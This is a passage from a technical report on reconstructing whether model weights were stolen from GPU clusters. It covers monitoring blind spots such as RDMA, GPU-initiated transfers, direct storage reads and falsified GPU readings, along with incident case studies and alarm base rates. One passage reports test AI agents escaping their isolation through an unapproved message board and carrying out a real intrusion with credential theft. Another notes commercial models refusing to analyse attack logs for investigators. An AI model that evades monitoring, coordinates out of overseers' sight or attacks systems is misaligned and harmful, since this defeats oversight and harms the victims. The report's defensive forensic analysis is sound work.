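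Companies already move weights between GPUs during reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers. The training GPUs regularly send updated weights to the GPUs that generate the answers. Licker and colleagues report transferring the weights of trillion-parameter models in 1.3 seconds. *TensorHub* (2026) compared two ways of moving 40 gigabytes between machines with eight GPUs each. Ray's shared object store took 32 seconds, and RDMA directly between the GPUs' memories took about 0.2 seconds. If a dashboard averaged network traffic over 15 seconds, the faster transfer would add only 2.7 gigabytes per second to one point on the graph, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary training traffic.

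A new inference server can also copy its weights from one that is already running. *FlashBoot* measured this feature in SGLang, an open-source inference server, and *DeepServe* copies weights this way over fast links between AI processors. The new server's accelerators receive the weights without a read from storage, so an investigator who listed only the machines that opened the checkpoint would miss some that held the model.

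*RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a paper on programmable network cards, points out that bypassing the operating system also bypasses its security features and access controls, and proposes adding the missing functions to the card. The gap is limited because RDMA seldom reaches beyond a data centre. *Joyride* (2025) explains that both machines need suitable network cards and that the protocols cannot cross the ordinary internet without specialised gateways. A stolen checkpoint would therefore normally have to leave over a conventional connection, which an agent on the exit machine can record. If a different machine read the checkpoint, however, an investigator could have records of the file being opened on one node and of an outgoing connection on another, but no record of the transfer between them.

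### Transfers that the GPU starts

In the older arrangement, a host process managed network transfers for the GPU. Now a program running on the GPU can write the request in GPU memory and notify the network card itself. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) explains that these steps look like the many other memory operations in a GPU program and produce no function call or other software event on the host.

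Researchers tested this gap by running a graph search on four GPUs. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, displayed each GPU's program as one uninterrupted block, while the researchers' own tracer recorded 2.7 million signals from the GPUs to the network card during the same program. This is close to a direct test of the gap, but a profiler is not a security agent. The conclusion that an agent would also miss the transfers is inferred from where agents collect their data.

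SigmaTrace can recover the time, type, size and remote address of each transfer, but it does not copy the data. It relies on the set-up, which still runs on the host, to learn which queues and memory regions the GPU will use. In a deliberately harsh test in which four GPUs shared one network card, individual operations took 22 to 46 percent longer when the tracer recovered every request. The graph search slowed by 11.5 percent.

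For transfers that the host starts, totals take up much less storage than a complete trace. In a benchmark on 128 GPUs, a complete trace took up 81 gigabytes, while a summary of how much data each participant sent to each of the others took up 3.5 megabytes. Collecting the summary slowed the benchmark by less than 2 percent. Baydamirli and Unat also summarised the traffic of a 671-billion-parameter model that was answering requests on four nodes. One node sent 15.9 gigabytes to another and received 12.3 gigabytes back.

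A summary like this would help an investigator who suspected that a checkpoint had moved between nodes. However, the tracer loads into the program it observes, under the same user's account. The engineer might accept it in her training job, but an intruder using her password would have no reason to include it in a copying job. The operator could rely on the tracer as a security record only if users could not run programs without it.

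### Direct transfers from storage to GPU memory

NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage lets data move between storage and GPU memory without being copied through host memory. NVIDIA's *Overview Guide* compares the sequences of calls a program makes with and without it. In both, the program first opens the file, and an audit file watch would record that open. With GPUDirect Storage, the program then registers the open file with NVIDIA's library and calls the library to read from it into GPU memory.

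The kernel's role depends on the storage system. Usually, NVIDIA's library passes the request to a kernel driver, which sends the operations through Linux's ordinary file system layer. An audit rule for read calls would probably miss these requests because the program never makes a read call. An agent that hooks functions deeper in the file system layer could in principle record them.

On the other route, the library and the storage vendor's software use RDMA directly from the program. Depending on the vendor, the keys that authorise the transfers may pass from one library to the other without going through the kernel. The host would then record the file opening and perhaps the RDMA set-up, but not the reads.

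The route can also change without anyone editing the program. If a node lacks the driver or the file system does not support direct transfers, the library falls back to ordinary reads through host memory. The same training script could therefore produce read records on one node and none on another. NVIDIA provides log files, statistics and function tracing for the product, but intends them for troubleshooting and measuring performance. To find out what a particular cluster records, an operator would have to load a test checkpoint on each type of node and check the resulting records.

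Some research prototypes run the file system itself on the GPU. If operators adopted such a design, the host might not even record that a file was opened.

### GPU memory

A program running on a GPU reads and writes GPU memory without making system calls, so an endpoint agent may report the host process that launched the program but not what the program did with the weights. For example, Trend Micro's list of events for its Linux agent includes memory reads and changes, presumably of host memory, but has no category for GPU activity or RDMA set-up.

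In a conference talk, *GPUs, the next frontier for security professionals*, Gould (2026) urged security teams to stop treating GPUs as black boxes. He leads engineering at Stealthium, which is building an endpoint detection product for GPUs, so he has a commercial interest in GPU monitoring. He recommends keeping tamper-evident records of every GPU operation, but his slides do not estimate the overhead. The 81-gigabyte trace from SigmaTrace suggests that recording everything would be impractical on a large cluster.

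According to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a defence, a model's weights usually occupy large, continuous blocks of GPU memory, and a thief who copied that memory would get both the weights and the data the model was processing.

Recent research has made more of what runs on a GPU observable, mainly to improve performance. *Xtrace* (2026) describes inserting probes into a GPU program to record, for example, when it reaches a given point. *gpu_ext* (2025) extends eBPF to GPUs, with tools that record when threads finish, how evenly they share the work and how long a program takes to start. Its hooks in the GPU driver added less than 0.2 percent overhead when unused. In another test, a GPU program took about 6,000 times longer to reach data on the host than data in GPU memory, so a practical recorder has to collect its data on the GPU and send it to the host later. *PASTA* (2026) collects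 events from the software that manages GPU programs and compares its role to that of eBPF on the host.

With such tools, an investigator might learn that an unfamiliar GPU program ran at 03:10 and how long it took. The timings do not identify the model whose weights the program read, and the investigator would need the scheduler's records to find which account ran it. A site would also have to run the tools continuously, whereas engineers normally turn on a profiler only to study a slow job.

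Forensic work on GPUs is at a similarly early stage. Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024) note in *A step in a new direction* that malware can keep its contents in GPU memory, which ordinary memory forensics (analysis of a copy of the host's memory) does not cover. They studied NVIDIA's open-source driver and matched its internal names to those in the closed-source version, so that developers can build forensic tools for both.

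Even a successful copy of GPU memory needs interpretation. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) recovered images from GPUs but found this harder than in host memory, because GPU memory keeps no descriptive data about the images. Weights can be easier to recognise. *GPUBreach* (2026) used simple statistics to match unlabelled copies to a family of language models, although fine-tuned versions closely resembled their base model. Finding a company's weights on a GPU would show that they had been on that node, but not whether anyone had copied them elsewhere. This evidence would also be lost if the GPUs were reset between jobs, as Guo and colleagues recommend for protecting data.

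### Intruders with administrator rights

The audit system and endpoint agents both depend on the host's kernel. An intruder with full administrator rights can stop programs, change their settings and, on many systems, add code to the kernel. The intruder can therefore stop the monitoring from reporting or make it report false information. A better agent would have the same limit, because it would still share the kernel with the intruder.

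Some settings make it harder to interfere with audit logging. According to *auditctl(8)*, the current manual for the command that loads audit rules, an administrator can lock the audit configuration until the next reboot, and the kernel then rejects and records any attempt to change it. Another option prevents login IDs from being changed once they are set, though this can cause problems in certain containers. These settings help against an intruder who knows only the standard commands. Undoing them requires a reboot, which the scheduler may record. However, because the kernel enforces the lock, someone who can alter the kernel can bypass it.

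A silenced node is easier to deal with than one that sends false reports. The central log service can raise an alert when a node that is still running jobs stops sending events, although staff have to separate such cases from ordinary faults. A node that keeps sending false reports appears healthy. At least one intrusion into GPU machines involved falsified GPU readings. The problem is familiar in digital forensics, and the 2025 US conference of the research organisation DFRWS included a paper by Roland Nagy on finding hidden kernel modules in memory snapshots.

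It therefore matters to an investigation when the intruder gained administrator rights. Events that the node had already sent to a separate log service remain reliable, unless the intruder also controlled that service. Later events from the node need support from another source, such as the storage system or the network. In the stolen-password example, the intruder has only the engineer's ordinary rights, so an agent's records of the copying job would be as trustworthy as its records of any other job. They would be less trustworthy on a rented bare-metal machine where her account has root.

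### What set-up records recover

Host monitoring may still be able to record the setup for transfers that bypass the kernel, because that setup usually goes through the kernel. A program has to open a checkpoint, register memory or create a connection before the fast transfers start. According to the Linux kernel documentation, programs create all RDMA resources through an open device file, so the kernel can track which resources belong to which process. The kernel also counts the memory that each process has locked in place for transfers, though it may count some of it more than once. Setup is rare compared with the transfers, so recording it should add very little overhead, even on a busy training node.

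The table lists what an operator could record for each route and what would still be missing, assuming that the kernel is trustworthy.

| Route | Set-up that the kernel handles | Still missing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| File read through host memory | Opening the file | Little, if a rule also logs reads | Manuals and tests of audit collection |
| Mapped file | Opening and mapping the file | Which parts the program used | Design documents |
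| Direct storage, through the kernel's file system layer | Opening the file | Little, if an agent hooks that layer | Design documents |
| Direct storage, through RDMA from the program | Opening the file, preparing RDMA | Time and size of each read | Design documents |
| RDMA that the host starts | Registering memory, creating the connection | Time, size and content of each transfer | Design documents |
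| RDMA that the GPU starts | The same | The same | Design documents and tests with performance tools |

Direct storage removes little evidence of thefts from shared storage, because a file watch normally records only the open anyway. An investigator who found that an unfamiliar program had opened the checkpoint would probably assume that it had read the whole file.

Set-up records are much less useful for transfers between nodes. Every large training job registers memory and creates RDMA connections, usually at the start of a run that may last for weeks. The records would look the same whether the job later sent only training results or also sent a complete copy of the weights. They would stand out mainly when a job had no reason to use RDMA, such as a data preparation script on a single node. An operator would probably have to write the audit rule or eBPF program for this, since endpoint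 agents may not include it.

Set-up records provide the least information about a transfer when the process that leaks the weights is also the one that legitimately loaded them. If an engineer's training job contains a malicious package, the job opens the right checkpoint under the right account and sets up the usual connections. The package can then read the weights from memory without opening the file again. The set-up records would all be accurate, but they would not distinguish the compromised run from the one before it.

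## Intrusions into GPU and machine-learning clusters

Reported intrusions show how much these gaps have mattered in practice. In most known intrusions into machine-learning clusters, the intruder aimed to mine cryptocurrency on the victim's processors. A few reports also mention model weights, usually to note that the intruder could have copied them. How much an investigator can learn from a case depends on how the intrusion was discovered, how long it lasted, which records existed and what nobody could establish from them.

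### ShadowRay, 2023 to 2024

Ray used to accept jobs without a login. Its developer, Anyscale, disputed the vulnerability listing for this (CVE-2023-48022) because it considered the lack of a login part of the design and intended Ray for closed networks. Many operators left Ray's management interface open to the internet anyway. In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running applications, reported that intruders had been submitting their own jobs to such clusters, in a campaign it named ShadowRay.

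An outside firm, Oligo Security, found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. Most already contained mining software or a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the intruder's through which the intruder types commands. The dispute over the flaw probably helped keep owners unaware, because many scanning tools skip disputed entries and Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not list this one.

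Oligo Security dates the first evidence to 5 September 2023 and says some machines were compromised for "at least 7 months", although its report appeared slightly less than seven months after that date. The date comes from the record of a job that opened a reverse shell on one cluster. Scan data also showed that an address linked to a miner installed in February 2024 had accepted connections since 5 September 2023, but an open port does not prove a break-in. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. It does not corroborate Oligo's dates because it takes them from Oligo's report, and the end date is only the month the report appeared.

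The true start could be earlier, because the researchers might have found no trace of an intrusion on a cluster that had since lost its dashboard in a restart.

Ray's job history, which contains the commands submitted as jobs, was the most useful record. On some clusters it showed that intruders had displayed the file holding the machine's password hashes, which are scrambled forms of the passwords. The researchers also found command histories on many machines, and credentials for databases and online services in the settings of running programs.

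Miners usually join a pool, a service that combines the work of many participants and shares the earnings. The pool's public leaderboard provided another record, one outside the victims' control. The command that started the mining program included the intruder's user name, and that user ranked 148th of 3,216 on the leaderboard. The ranking confirms that the mining made money, but it does not show which victims' machines contributed.

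Ray's job history would not show an intruder copying model weights through a reverse shell, because commands sent through the shell bypass Ray. The history contains only the job that opened the connection. An endpoint agent on the node would have recorded each program the intruder started through the shell. Some of the miners ran entirely in memory, so an investigator who examined only the disk would have missed them.

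### ShadowRay 2.0, 2025

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a later campaign by different intruders against the same open interface. Oligo's researchers looked at exposed clusters again after noticing that some of the company's customers ran Ray, and in early November 2025 they found new compromises around the world. None of the customers was a victim, so outsiders had again made the discovery. The operation could have begun in September 2024, in which case it ran for about 14 months before anyone described it publicly.

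The campaign's best-known number is Lumelsky and Elbaz's count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. They confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract intruders.

Ray's job history was again the main source of evidence, and this time the researchers could watch some of the intruders' jobs while they ran. One reverse shell had been open for 22 hours. The intruders were also reading the history, which anyone on the internet could open, and they used error messages from their failed jobs to correct their next attempts.

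The intruders also kept their scripts in a public GitLab repository, from which infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes. The repository's history showed what the intruders had changed and when, without relying on victims' logs. GitLab removed the repository on 5 November, after Oligo reported it. Five days later the intruders were using GitHub, and when GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, they opened another within two hours.

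Ray's dashboard wrongly showed 0 percent GPU use on at least one cluster while a mining process held 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute the difference to the miner running as a subprocess, which the dashboard did not count. The memory figure alone would not have looked odd to an operator, because an inference server also keeps its weights in GPU memory while it waits for requests.

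Processor use was easier to notice. Some of the intruders' programs used only about 60 percent of a cluster's resources to avoid attention. But on one cluster of more than a thousand active nodes, 60 percent were running at full processor load, and renting those machines would have cost over $3 million a year. An ordinary graph of processor use would have shown the load without any security software.

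Several criminal groups were using the same clusters and shutting down one another's miners. Ray's history contained no credentials. An investigator could sometimes tell the groups apart by the addresses their jobs downloaded software from, but a command that only read a file would contain no such address.

### What the evidence shows about stolen models

For both campaigns, the published evidence is much stronger for mining and credential theft than for model theft. Researchers found the mining programs running. The 2024 job history shows that the command to display password hashes succeeded, and Lumelsky and Elbaz state as fact that the 2025 intruders took credentials for a production database.

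Both reports make more cautious claims about models. Oligo Security wrote in 2024 that an attacker "could" steal models or infect them during training. In 2025 the researchers found model weights on some compromised machines and concluded that attackers could have stolen those too. A network drive attached to one server held a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. The 2025 report puts the archive's extracted size in petabytes, but that would require compression of at least 4,000 to 1, which is implausible for an archive containing model weights because they barely compress.

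These findings show that the files were there and that an intruder could reach them. Showing that someone copied one would take evidence such as a job that read the file and sent it elsewhere, or a network record of a large outgoing transfer at the right time. The intruders had ample time, since the archive would take about half an hour to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The owner or its cloud provider might have kept traffic records that could show whether anyone copied a file, but neither report includes any.

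Some retellings state as fact what the original report said attackers could do. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*, a think tank's commentary on the first campaign, lists corrupting AI models among the things the incident "has allowed attackers to" do. The original report describes intruders who were in a position to alter a model, but no model that they altered. A reader who counts thefts or sabotage from secondary accounts would therefore miscount ShadowRay.

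The evidence is no better for the opposite conclusion, that the models were safe because the intruders only wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Anyone with a reverse shell could have copied a checkpoint without leaving an entry in the job history, and more than one group broke into the clusters.

### REF3364 and falsified GPU readings

In late October 2026 Elastic Security Labs, part of a company that sells an endpoint agent, observed a mining operation it tracks as REF3364. According to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026), which summarises Elastic's findings, the intruder entered through an exposed Ray component that runs jobs. Some of the first jobs listed the machine's GPUs and sent the list to an outside server. The intruder then opened a reverse shell, added a login key to keep access, and later obtained root.

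The intruder then installed a rootkit, software that hid selected processes, files and network connections from other programs on the machine. The intruder also replaced part of the NVIDIA software that monitoring tools use to get GPU readings. The replacement reported GPU use of 0 percent, along with random values for temperature (36 to 46 degrees Celsius) and power draw (100 to 200 watts).

An operator of the REF3364 machines would have seen the same 0 percent as in the 2025 campaign, but for a different reason. In 2025, Ray's dashboard failed to count the miner, but NVIDIA's tool could still have shown that the GPUs were busy. On the REF3364 machines, NVIDIA's tool also gave false readings, and any dashboard that took its data from the same library might have done so too. Comparing two tools on the node would not have helped if both relied on the altered software.

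A false reading of 180 watts with no work in progress might have puzzled someone who knew the hardware, because many data-centre GPUs draw less than 100 watts when idle. It probably would not have triggered an automatic alert, since operators usually set alerts for GPUs that run too hot or draw too much power.

Investigators still recovered a good deal of evidence. The Hacker News describes the submitted jobs, the added key, the directory where the intruder assembled the tools, and how the rootkit was set to load from the boot image on disk at every startup. A routine reboot between jobs would therefore leave the rootkit in place. A diskless node that receives a clean image over the network would lose it, unless the intruder had altered the central image.

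The account does not include how the attacker obtained root after the login key was added. Salim Bitam, the researcher quoted in the article, begins his description "after obtaining root". Without the time of that step, an investigator cannot tell which of the node's records predate it and are still trustworthy. Without the method, an investigator also cannot tell whether other nodes with the same image have the same weakness.

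REF3364 is a confirmed case of mining, and the published findings contain no sign that the intruder copied a model. But the concealment would have hidden a copying program as well as it hid the miner, and the intruder had also installed a separate backdoor as a second way into the machine. Because the host's process list and GPU readings were both false, they could provide little evidence of whether a model was copied.

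### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face, a public host of models and datasets, published an account of a break-in on 16 July 2026, within days of detecting it. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents ran from beginning to end. The account is useful mainly as evidence of how well a victim with good records can reconstruct events. It shows less about GPU nodes because the intrusion began on a worker machine that processes uploaded datasets.

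A malicious dataset made the worker run the intruder's code. The agents then gained control of the node, collected credentials for the company's cloud services and clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Endpoint detection agents or audit rules on the GPU nodes alone would have missed the start of this sequence. Even if only the GPU nodes in a cluster hold weights, intruders can still enter through the machines that prepare their data.

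Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, unlike the owners of the Ray clusters. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security telemetry, and the connection between several signals exposed the attack. The company does not list the signals or say how long after the first one a person responded. It later made a change that alerts a responder to a high-severity signal "in minutes, any day of the week". Since the agents had moved between clusters over a weekend, the change suggests that earlier alerts reached staff more slowly than the company wanted, which would be a failure of response even though recording had worked.

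Logging captured more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face analysed them with its own AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models over the internet, but they refused to process the attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

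The disclosure calls this the "full attacker action log" but doesn't make clear where it came from. A log from the victim's platform shows what happened on the machines that kept records, while one from the attacker's machines shows what the attacker tried, including commands that failed. Investigators have to match an attacker-side log against the platform's records to learn what each command did. The disclosure also mentions "tens of thousands" of automated actions, a vaguer figure than the 17,000 events. Some actions may have gone unrecorded, or the phrase may be imprecise.

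Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It verified that its published packages and container images were clean, which an organisation can do by comparing files with known good copies. It found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, which is a weaker finding. Neither check can show whether somebody read or copied a file, because doing so leaves the file unchanged. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

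Any such assessment also depends on a list of the machines the intruder reached. The company rebuilt the nodes it had identified as compromised and replaced the affected credentials, but the agents had collected credentials that could work elsewhere. A finding of no evidence applies to the nodes and services whose records someone examined, and it means much less for a node that nobody suspected or that kept no records.

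OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident attributed the attack to the company's own agents, which had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

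Researchers could use this material to examine what the agents were trying to do as well as what they did. It was available because the attacker turned out to be software belonging to a company that kept records and let outsiders study them. The victim of an ordinary thief has only its own logs and whatever it can get from service providers.

### Records on intruders' and third parties' machines

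Investigators sometimes get the attacker's records by luck. In September 2026 Amazon found a server, open to the internet without a login, that hackers had used to direct AI agents against universities in East Asia. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports that the server held the operators' prompts and settings and a log of the agents' activity, from which Amazon reconstructed about 48 hours of attacks. Amazon attributed the campaign, with moderate confidence, to a group linked to China, based on the language of the prompts, the time stamps and the choice of targets.

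The agents entered one university network through an application for labelling medical images. Despite the article's title, the 11 minutes is how long they took to gain the ability to write files to the server, and they obtained root in a later session. The operator then gave them a connection into the internal network and directed them to more machines. The agents also tried to break into a university's GPU server, where they identified about 80 user names and tried more than 30,000 credential combinations over six hours without getting in.

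Even a GPU server without an endpoint agent normally records failed logins, so the university probably had evidence of this attempt. IBTimes UK does not mention whether any of the universities noticed. If nobody was monitoring a server attacked at this rate, that would be another failure of response. The recovered log covers only what the agents did from that one server, so it cannot show whether the same operators used other machines or stolen passwords.

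Attacks on academic computing predate the current AI clusters. In May 2020 ARCHER, then the UK's national academic supercomputer, and several German university clusters closed to users after intruders logged in with stolen credentials. As in the stolen-password example, such an intruder uses the account of an authorized user.

Network operators hold a different kind of outside record. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes a network of hijacked machines that had been running since April 2026. Most of its victims ran outdated versions of open-source AI services such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models, and Ollama, which runs models on the user's own hardware. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the telecommunications company Lumen, found the network in June while investigating a flaw in an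 unrelated product, when a compromised machine contacted a server the intruders used to control their victims.

The infected machines read the address of their current control server from a public file on GitHub. The file's history showed that the intruders had edited it 11 times since 13 April, moving to a new server each time. Black Lotus Labs could use that history and its own traffic data to date the campaign and count the victims without examining their logs. But traffic data cannot show which files an intruder opened. The malware gave its operators a remote shell, and the researchers regard AI servers as attractive targets partly because they can be a source of intelligence. Only the victims' own records could show whether the operators looked for any.

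| Case | How it came to light | Known length | Main records | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay | Researchers examined exposed clusters | Almost 7 months | Ray job history, mining pool ranking | Whether anyone copied a model |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Researchers examined exposed clusters | Possibly 14 months | Ray job history, the intruders' code repositories | Whether anyone copied a model, and which group did what |
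| REF3364 | A security company observed it | Seen in late October 2026 | Ray jobs, files left on the host | How the intruder obtained root |
| Hugging Face | The victim's own monitoring | A weekend | Log of over 17,000 events, later the attacker's side | Effect on customers' data, as of 16 July 2026 |
| East Asian universities | Amazon found the attackers' server | About 48 hours | The attackers' prompts and activity log | Whether the universities noticed |
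| Botnet on AI services | Telemetry from a network operator | April 2026 onwards | Network traffic, history of a public file | What the intruders read |

### Intrusions that nobody reports

Published cases are a poor sample of all intrusions. In the table, only Hugging Face detected the intruder on its own systems and published the result. The other cases came from security companies and network operators, which see mainly what they can reach from outside or what their customers' machines report. They would not see an intruder who used an engineer's stolen password to copy a checkpoint inside a private cluster. If the node kept no record either, the theft would go unreported, and the least monitored organisations would appear to have the fewest break-ins.

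Mining is also much easier to notice than copying model weights. A miner occupies processors for weeks, stays in contact with a pool, and can raise the bill on rented machines. A copying job may run for half an hour. Akamai's *Cryptominers’ Anatomy* describes the typical miner of 2024 as "highly noisy" and its attacks as untargeted. Akamai, which carries a large share of internet traffic, ranked the affected industries by their connections to public mining pools and found higher education among the most affected. There is no comparable list of addresses to check for stolen weights, which a thief could send to an ordinary cloud storage account.

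Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all mining intrusions are noticed and reported, but only one in twenty thefts of model weights. If the two were equally common, there would be ten reports of mining for each report of theft. If 20 thefts had taken place, the chance that none had been reported would be 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. A published record with many mining cases and no confirmed theft of weights from a GPU cluster is therefore compatible with either a fair number of thefts or none, and incident reports alone are not enough to tell which.

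Some miners have also become harder to detect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* describes a campaign on ordinary Linux servers that the security company Group-IB identified in May 2026. The intruders obtained root but worked under several low-privileged accounts, because root activity tends to raise alerts. They also stopped logging services and altered the login records, which left little trace on disk of how they had gained root. Group-IB advised organisations to forward logs immediately to an outside system where an intruder cannot change them.

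In that case, an investigator who trusted the servers' own records would have suspected the owners of the accounts the intruders used. Mining is the intrusion outsiders notice most easily, yet these intruders nearly removed the evidence. Someone who only wanted to copy one checkpoint would have had less to hide and would not have needed to stay.

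## Establishing whether weights were read after a compromise

Nobody established whether the ShadowRay intruders copied any model weights. The same question arises in much smaller incidents, such as when an intruder runs code on one inference node for three days.

In this hypothetical case, the weights take up 1 terabyte. On Monday at 08:00 the inference server fetched the checkpoint from a cloud bucket, saved it on the node's local disk and loaded it into GPU memory. On Tuesday at 09:00 an intruder used a flaw in the server's software to start a program, which ran under the server's account without root privileges. On Friday at 09:00 an engineer noticed the program. She disconnected the node from the network but left it switched on, because a reboot would have wiped its memory.

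The investigator has to find out whether the intruder could read the weights, whether any program read them, and whether the data then left the organisation. Each question needs different evidence.

### The case with default records

The Linux kernel keeps the start time of every running process but nothing about processes that have finished. The intruder's program, which is still running, started on Tuesday at 09:00, so the investigator can say only that the intrusion lasted at least three days.

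The inference server has to read the checkpoint files, so its account has permission to do so. The intruder's program ran under that account and could therefore have read every file.

Default records contain almost nothing about whether the intruder read the weights. The inference server logged the model's name on Monday and one line for each web request since. The node has no endpoint agent or audit rules, and the storage provider did not log reads. The access time that Linux stores with each file is one possible clue. Linux normally updates it when a process reads the file, though usually no more than once a day. If the checkpoint's access time is Wednesday at 14:00, some process read the file while the intruder was on the node, but that could have been a backup program. If the access time is still Monday at 08:00, that is slight evidence against a read. But many operators turn off access-time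 updates on data disks to reduce writes, and the account that owns a file can change its access time.

Performance metrics may help more. Monitoring systems usually record a running total of the bytes a node has sent, so the investigator can work out how much it sent in three days. Sending 1 terabyte in that time takes an average of only 31 megabits per second, which would be invisible on a graph scaled for a 100-gigabit network card. But if the node normally sends 20 gigabytes a day, the theft would raise the three-day total from 60 to 1,060 gigabytes.

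A smaller increase would not rule out a theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US research organisation, notes that models can perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. It adds that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate "expert" networks. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy takes up 250 gigabytes, and a quarter of that copy takes up 62.5. Sending 62.5 gigabytes over three days would roughly double the node's normal traffic, which a busy week might also do. For limits on outgoing data, RAND advises assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. An investigator could sensibly use the same margin and treat any unexplained 100 gigabytes of outgoing data as a possible copy.

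The traffic total does not include destinations and may leave out transfers that bypass the kernel. From default records, the investigator can conclude only that the intruder was able to copy the weights and, if traffic was close to normal, that a full-precision copy probably did not leave over the node's ordinary network connection.

### An empty storage log

Suppose the company had turned on read logging for its checkpoint bucket, and the log showed about 10,000 requests on Monday morning, each for 100 megabytes of the checkpoint, and none from Tuesday to Friday. An investigator who searched only the days of the intrusion would find no reads of the weights and might report that nobody had taken them.

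The log completely and accurately records fetches of the weights to the node, but not reads of the copies already there. The node held the weights on its disk and in memory, so the intruder had no reason to fetch them again. The only entries are from the legitimate load, before the intruder arrived.

The investigator can still use the storage log to find out whether the intruder used the node's credentials to fetch other models. The investigator can also compare the number of complete downloads with the number of inference server starts. On a node that keeps no local copy, each start should match one download, so five downloads and four starts would leave one download unexplained, even if all five appear under the same machine role.

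### The case with fuller records

Now suppose the node ran an endpoint agent that reported process starts and network connections, and an audit rule covered the checkpoint directory on the local disk. The node immediately sent every record to a separate log service. A network device at the edge of the cluster recorded the source, destination and size of each outgoing transfer.

In one version of events, the agent reports on Tuesday at 09:00 that the inference server started a command shell, which it never does in normal operation. This suggests that the attacker got in through the server's software. The investigator can search earlier records for the same event to check whether the intrusion began before Tuesday. At 09:40 the shell starts a copying program, and the audit log shows it opening all 200 checkpoint files, one every 50 seconds.

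The audit log does not show how much of each file the program read, but the timing suggests that it read them in full. Each file holds 5 gigabytes, so 50 seconds per file corresponds to 100 megabytes per second, a plausible speed for reading a whole file and sending it over a network. A program that only tested whether it could open the files would have finished all 200 almost at once. The network device recorded 1 terabyte, the total size of the files, going to an unfamiliar address between 09:40 and about 12:27. The investigator can conclude that the intruder copied the weights during that period.

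In another version of the incident, the audit log shows only the inference server opening the checkpoint, on Monday. The audit system's lost-record counter is zero, and nothing suggests that the intruder gained root. The investigator can conclude that the intruder's program did not open the checkpoint files.

But the weights were also in memory, where reading them leaves no file record. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious process extract private data, possibly including weights, from GPU memory on the same machine. Code running inside the inference server's own process would not need such a flaw to read the weights.

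The network record then becomes the main evidence. Suppose the node sent 60 gigabytes to the company's gateway, its usual volume for three days, and 0.4 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. That address received at most 0.04 percent of the one-terabyte checkpoint. The gateway traffic is harder to rule out as a route for the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how a compromised inference server could send out weights within its answers, at companies whose data centres often exchange hundreds of gigabytes a day with the outside. But 60 gigabytes is only 6 percent of the checkpoint, and customers would have noticed if all of it had been weights instead of answers.

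A limit calculated for one node holds only if the intruder controlled no others. The same paper gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. An investigator who judged each server separately would miss the theft because each one sent so little. The investigator therefore has to search other nodes for the same signs of entry and add up their traffic. The intruder could also have copied the weights to a second node inside the cluster and sent them out from there, in which case the edge device would list the second node as the source.

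If that search finds nothing, the investigator can say that the intruder did not open the checkpoint files and that no useful copy went directly from this node to an unfamiliar address. The intruder could still have copied part of the weights from memory, though the records make this unlikely.

### Alarms on reads of the weights

Alarms on reads of the weights would be mostly false, because legitimate reads vastly outnumber thefts. Suppose a company has 1,000 inference servers, and each loads the model four times a day because of restarts, updates and changes in demand. That makes 1.46 million loads a year. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them raises 1,460 false alarms a year, or four a day, against perhaps one theft.

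If a detector flags a fraction f of N legitimate reads a year and a fraction d of T thefts, the share of its alarms that are real is dT / (dT + fN). With 1.46 million legitimate reads a year, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and one theft that the detector is certain to catch, that share is 1 in 1,461. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only one read in 1.46 million.

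At half an hour each, the false alarms would take 730 hours a year, less than half of one analyst's working time. But the analyst would on average dismiss about 730 alarms before reaching the real one, and by then would expect it to be another restart.

Each row of the table adds a condition to the row above, which reduces the number sharply. The table is based on the assumptions that an unfamiliar program opens the weights once for every 10,000 loads, usually because an engineer is testing something, that one in ten of these cases involves an unusual account, that one in five of those falls outside a planned restart or maintenance period, and that one in ten of those is followed by a large transfer to an unfamiliar address.

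| Alarm condition | False alarms a year | Record it needs | Theft it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar program opens the weights | 146 | Program name for each file open | Code inside the server's own process |
| Unusual account | 15 | Personal or per-job credentials | Use of the server's account |
| Unusual time | 3 | Restart and maintenance logs, accurate clocks | Copying during a restart |
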